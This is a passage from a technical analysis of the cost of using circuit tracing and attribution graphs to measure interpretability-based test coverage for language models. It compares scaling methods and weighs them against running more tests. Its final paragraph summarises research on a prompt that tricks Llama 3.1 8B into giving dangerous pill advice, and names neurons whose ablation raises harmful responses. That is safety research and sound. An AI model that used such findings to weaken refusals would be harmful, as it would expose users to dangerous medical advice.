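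Functional comparisons require running the model again. To check whether an earlier circuit already explains the model's behavior on a new prompt, testers ablate everything outside the circuit and run the model once. Checking a prompt against 1,000 earlier circuits takes 1,000 forward passes, which adds a fifth to the compute needed to trace the prompt's graph.

### Larger models and long transcripts

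If the number of traced nodes stays the same, the compute needed for a graph grows in proportion to the number of parameters. Computing graphs for the 100,000 prompts on a model with 70 billion parameters would take about 2,400 GPU-hours.

Longer prompts are a bigger problem because they increase the compute for each pass and also activate more features. Hanna and colleagues note that the number of active features grows linearly with prompt length, so the compute needed to trace all of them grows with the square of the length. With 235 active features per token, as in the Claude 3.5 Haiku transcoder, a 32-token prompt reaches the library's default limit of 7,500 feature nodes.

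An AI agent that browses files and runs commands can produce a transcript of 50,000 tokens, a thousand times as long as the prompts in the budget. With 5,000 traced nodes, one graph would take about 42 minutes of GPU time. If the number of nodes also grew a thousandfold, to 5 million, the graph would take about 690 hours, and its full table of edges would take up 100 terabytes. These figures leave out the extra compute that attention needs for long texts.

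Each graph also explains the choice of a single next token, so if the agent wrote 10,000 tokens in the transcript, explaining all of them would take 10,000 graphs. Testers would have to choose a few decisive moments, such as the token where the agent decides whether to delete a file, and would need some other method to find them.

Researchers already avoid long inputs. *CodeCircuit* (2026), which uses attribution graphs to predict whether generated code is correct, limits each graph to 8,192 features on a version of Gemma-2 2B and skips prompts longer than 550 characters. A coverage score calculated this way would not measure behaviour that appears only in long conversations.

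### Tracing fewer prompts and fewer nodes

The simplest way to reduce the computation is to trace graphs only for prompts that activate an unusual combination of features. Testers could find these by recording the active features on all 100,000 prompts, which takes about as much computation as a few forward passes per prompt. If 5% of prompts were selected, tracing would take 3.5 GPU-hours instead of 69.

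This saving is a projection, and a filter based on active features would miss prompts on which the model connects familiar features in a new way. Testers can estimate how many it misses by tracing a random sample of the rejected prompts. Tracing 1,000 of them takes about 42 minutes. If 30 of those contain new paths, the filter has missed about 3% of the 95,000 prompts it rejected, or 2,850.

Tracing 500 nodes instead of 5,000 takes a tenth of the computation. Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) provide some support for using small graphs in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*. They searched for the part of a model that, at a given size, best reproduces the full model's output. In a variety of language models, a small part made up mostly of early-layer nodes could reproduce the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. Small graphs may therefore be enough to explain a model's usual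 answer, but they are less suitable for studying rare outputs, which testers often care about more.

Neuron circuits don't require training a transcoder, so testers can trace them on a new version of a model immediately. In their study of subject–verb agreement, Arora and colleagues needed one backward pass to rank the neurons with relevance patching, compared with ten for integrated gradients, and relevance patching gave more faithful circuits in almost all settings. Finding the edges between neurons still takes further backward passes, although *ADAG* speeds these up by processing them in batches. *ADAG* also extended the method to Qwen3 32B, a model four times as large as the one it timed.

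### Proposals for scalable extraction

Three methods from 2026 aim to find circuits in large models with less computation. Each produces one circuit or ranking for a whole task, so their running times are not directly comparable with the time to trace one prompt.

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduced CircuitLasso, which replaces backward passes with regression. It runs the model forward on many prompts, records the activations, and predicts each component's activation from those of earlier components. A penalty pushes most coefficients to zero, and the remaining ones become the edges of the circuit.

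Yin and colleagues measured the savings on 17 tasks, most of which used small transformers built to contain a known circuit. They compared CircuitLasso with edge attribution patching, which applies attribution patching to connections (edges). The error in the table is the average number of edges that differ from the correct circuit.

| Method | Error | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| CircuitLasso | 3.16 edges | 16.3 seconds |
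| Edge attribution patching | 3.61 edges | 33.7 seconds |
| Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients | 2.98 edges | 49.1 seconds |

CircuitLasso was three times as fast as the most accurate of the three methods and made only slightly more errors. Missing edges made up 81% of those errors, and testers would never look for an edge that is not on the list. The researchers also report a larger speedup on Gemma-2-9B, where selecting the features behind a prediction took 107 seconds instead of 908. But that experiment ranked features in a single layer, so it does not show how long a full circuit would take to compute in a model of that size.

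CircuitLasso infers its edges from statistical dependencies, without intervening on the model, so an edge can reflect correlation rather than causation. On GPT-2 small, it connected a feature for hunger and thirst to one for words ending in "-self". Yin and colleagues call this link spurious and suggest that the two often appear in the same training sentences.

The fixed list of edges could help measure coverage because it provides the denominator that attribution graphs lack. Yin and colleagues explain single decisions by multiplying a feature's coefficient by its activation on the prompt. If testers did the same for every edge, scoring a prompt would take one forward pass. However, the score could not detect an edge that was missing from the original data, so it might miss a new mechanism entirely.

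*Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (Uddin, Alam and Pasha, 2026) makes the most ambitious claims. Its method groups the nodes of an attribution graph into larger and larger clusters, then searches from the largest clusters down, using a trained neural network to choose which ones to expand. The paper reports that extracting a circuit for a modular arithmetic task in GPT-2 small took 180 seconds, compared with 2,340 for ACDC. It also reports that ACDC ran out of memory on a model with 1.4 billion parameters, while the new method scaled to 70 billion.

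The circuits became less faithful as the models grew. On the arithmetic task, the circuit alone kept 97% of the full model's accuracy in GPT-2 small, 87% in Llama-7B and 82% in Llama-70B. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the circuit kept 74% of Llama-7B's accuracy. The method also leaves out attention circuits.

Some of the reported times contradict each other. One table gives 28,400 seconds (7.9 hours) for the 70-billion-parameter model, and another gives 28.4 hours for the same size. A third table lists the method as taking 0.3 times as long without the hierarchy. The hierarchy is supposed to save time, so this figure makes sense only if the column shows speed. The comparison search, described as exhaustive, took 14,400 seconds to find 47 nodes, but trying every subset of those 47 in that time would have required testing about 10 billion subsets a second. Until someone repeats the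 measurements, they are weak evidence that circuit extraction is practical at 70 billion parameters.

The third approach is to learn an order of importance by training. In the larger experiments in *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora and colleagues used 5,000 training steps per task, each with a forward and a backward pass, for a total of about 10,000 passes. That is twice as many as one attribution graph with 5,000 nodes requires, but the result applies to the whole task. Two older methods, which need a separate training run for each circuit size, took about 50 times as much compute when the researchers tested a full range of sizes. Learning an order saves compute when studying a task, but training a separate one for each of 100,000 prompts would take twice as many passes as tracing their graphs.

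### Graphs or more tests

The same computation could go toward running more tests. A test with a 50-token prompt and a 200-token answer from the 2-billion-parameter model takes about 10^12 operations, so one attribution graph takes as many operations as 1,000 such tests, and 100,000 graphs take as many as 100 million.

If a failure occurs on one in a million ordinary prompts, 100,000 random tests have about a 10% chance of triggering it. Another 100 million would trigger it about 100 times. Where a program can check the answers, as in arithmetic, path coverage would have to make testing far more efficient to justify the extra computation.

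The comparison changes when checking answers takes a lot of compute. A 70-billion-parameter model that reads each prompt and answer would add about 3.5 × 10^13 operations per test, so a graph would take only as much compute as 28 checked tests. The compute for 100,000 graphs would then be enough for 2.8 million checked tests, which would still have about a 94% chance of triggering the one-in-a-million failure.

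Human review is even more expensive. At one minute per answer, reviewers would need 1,667 hours to check 100,000 answers, compared with 69 GPU-hours to trace the graphs. If the graphs let reviewers skip 1% of the answers, they would save almost 17 hours of work, which probably costs more than the $200 of GPU time. But this helps only if reviewers can safely skip answers whose graphs look familiar, and a prompt can fail even when it repeats an earlier path.

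Tracing can also provide information that more tests would not. *ADAG* analysed 150 variants of a prompt that tricks Llama 3.1 8B Instruct into giving dangerous advice about pills, with success rates from 0% to 88.5%. Tracing revealed a group of 13 neurons, active on the word "pills", whose influence was higher on the variants that succeeded less often. With these neurons set to zero on the original prompt, 88% of responses contained harmful advice, compared with 20% when their activations were doubled. Setting them to zero also made 21% of responses incoherent, so some of the effect may come from general damage. At the speed measured on the arithmetic prompts, 150 graphs would take about 22 GPU-minutes, so tracing a few hundred prompts around a known failure takes little compute even where tracing every test would take a lot.
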